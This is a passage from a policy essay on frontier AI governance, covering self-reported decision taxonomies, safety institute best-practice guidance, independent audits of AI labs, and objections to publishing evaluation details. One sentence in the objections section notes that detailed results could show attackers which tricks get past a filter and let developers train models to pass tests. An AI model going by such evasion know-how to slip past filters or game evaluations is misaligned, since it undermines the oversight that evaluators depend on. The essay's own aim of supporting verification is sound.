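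The taxonomy seems to be the best available idea for studying convergence, because it records decisions at a fixed set of points and could be repeated every year. But companies would fill in the entries themselves, and for each step a lawyer could write a paragraph that fits any decision. The taxonomy would show what companies claim to have decided, and somebody would still have to check those claims.

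### Best practice and independent verification

The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the controls the institute considers most urgent, especially for risks that now arise while a model is still in development. The institute hopes this could later inform formal standards but is not trying to impose requirements. Its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of similar bodies finished its first guidance on evaluation in July. The network's members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China.

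If companies adopted the same methods, their results would be easier to compare. The risk is that the companies would write those methods themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan by those three developers to launch, by early 2027, a standards body without government oversight. The chemical industry also wrote its own code, and the firms that adopted it cut their pollution no faster than the firms that didn't.

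Forms and taxonomies leave developers' claims unchecked, a problem that independent verification addresses. In a report published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of independent verification as one of ten gaps in the country's approach. The MPs observe that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or any action when the government and a company disagree about safety.

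Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos 5.1 before release. When access depends on goodwill, evidence is not missing at random. A company can withhold access when it has the most to hide, or just when it is busiest, and outsiders can't tell which.

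A first round of audits may be close. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to put minimum internal standards for technical controls in place by 31 January. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order of the dates is also a little worrying, because if each company writes its own standards and its auditor then checks them, all six could pass with different levels of safety. Any published audit of xAI would still fill a gap, since it has none now.

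### Objections to more disclosure

The security objection is partly right. Attackers can learn from detailed results which tricks get past a filter, and a developer can use them to train its model to pass a test. In 2024 the AI Security Institute kept its detailed results and methods private to prevent manipulation, according to techUK (2024). But much of what a comparison needs is harmless to publish, such as the date a test ended and whether an outsider carried it out.

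Trade secrets are harder to handle, because a rival could learn something even from dates and verdicts. If a company reports that in May it tested whether a new model could automate research, competitors know roughly how far along the company is. One remedy is to give the details to a verifier, who publishes only whether the company met a shared standard. The public can't check the reasoning, but this is still much better than no disclosure. It works only if the verifier is free to publish an unfavorable result.

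The strongest objection to standardising is that it is too early. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma for governments, which can entrench policies that don't work if they make rules too soon but leave people exposed if they wait too long. If a biology exam had been made compulsory in 2024, we would now learn very little from it because every leading model would pass.

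This is a good argument against a fixed set of tests, but a weaker one against a fixed reporting form. A company can use a new test every month and report which test it used, on which model and when. Whoever owns the form will still have to revise it as it becomes outdated. A form written in 2024 would probably have covered only public releases and missed the internal testing in which the worst accidents of 2026 took place. Each revision makes one year harder to compare with the next. Statistical agencies deal with this by asking the old and new questions together for one round, which would be a modest burden for companies of this size.
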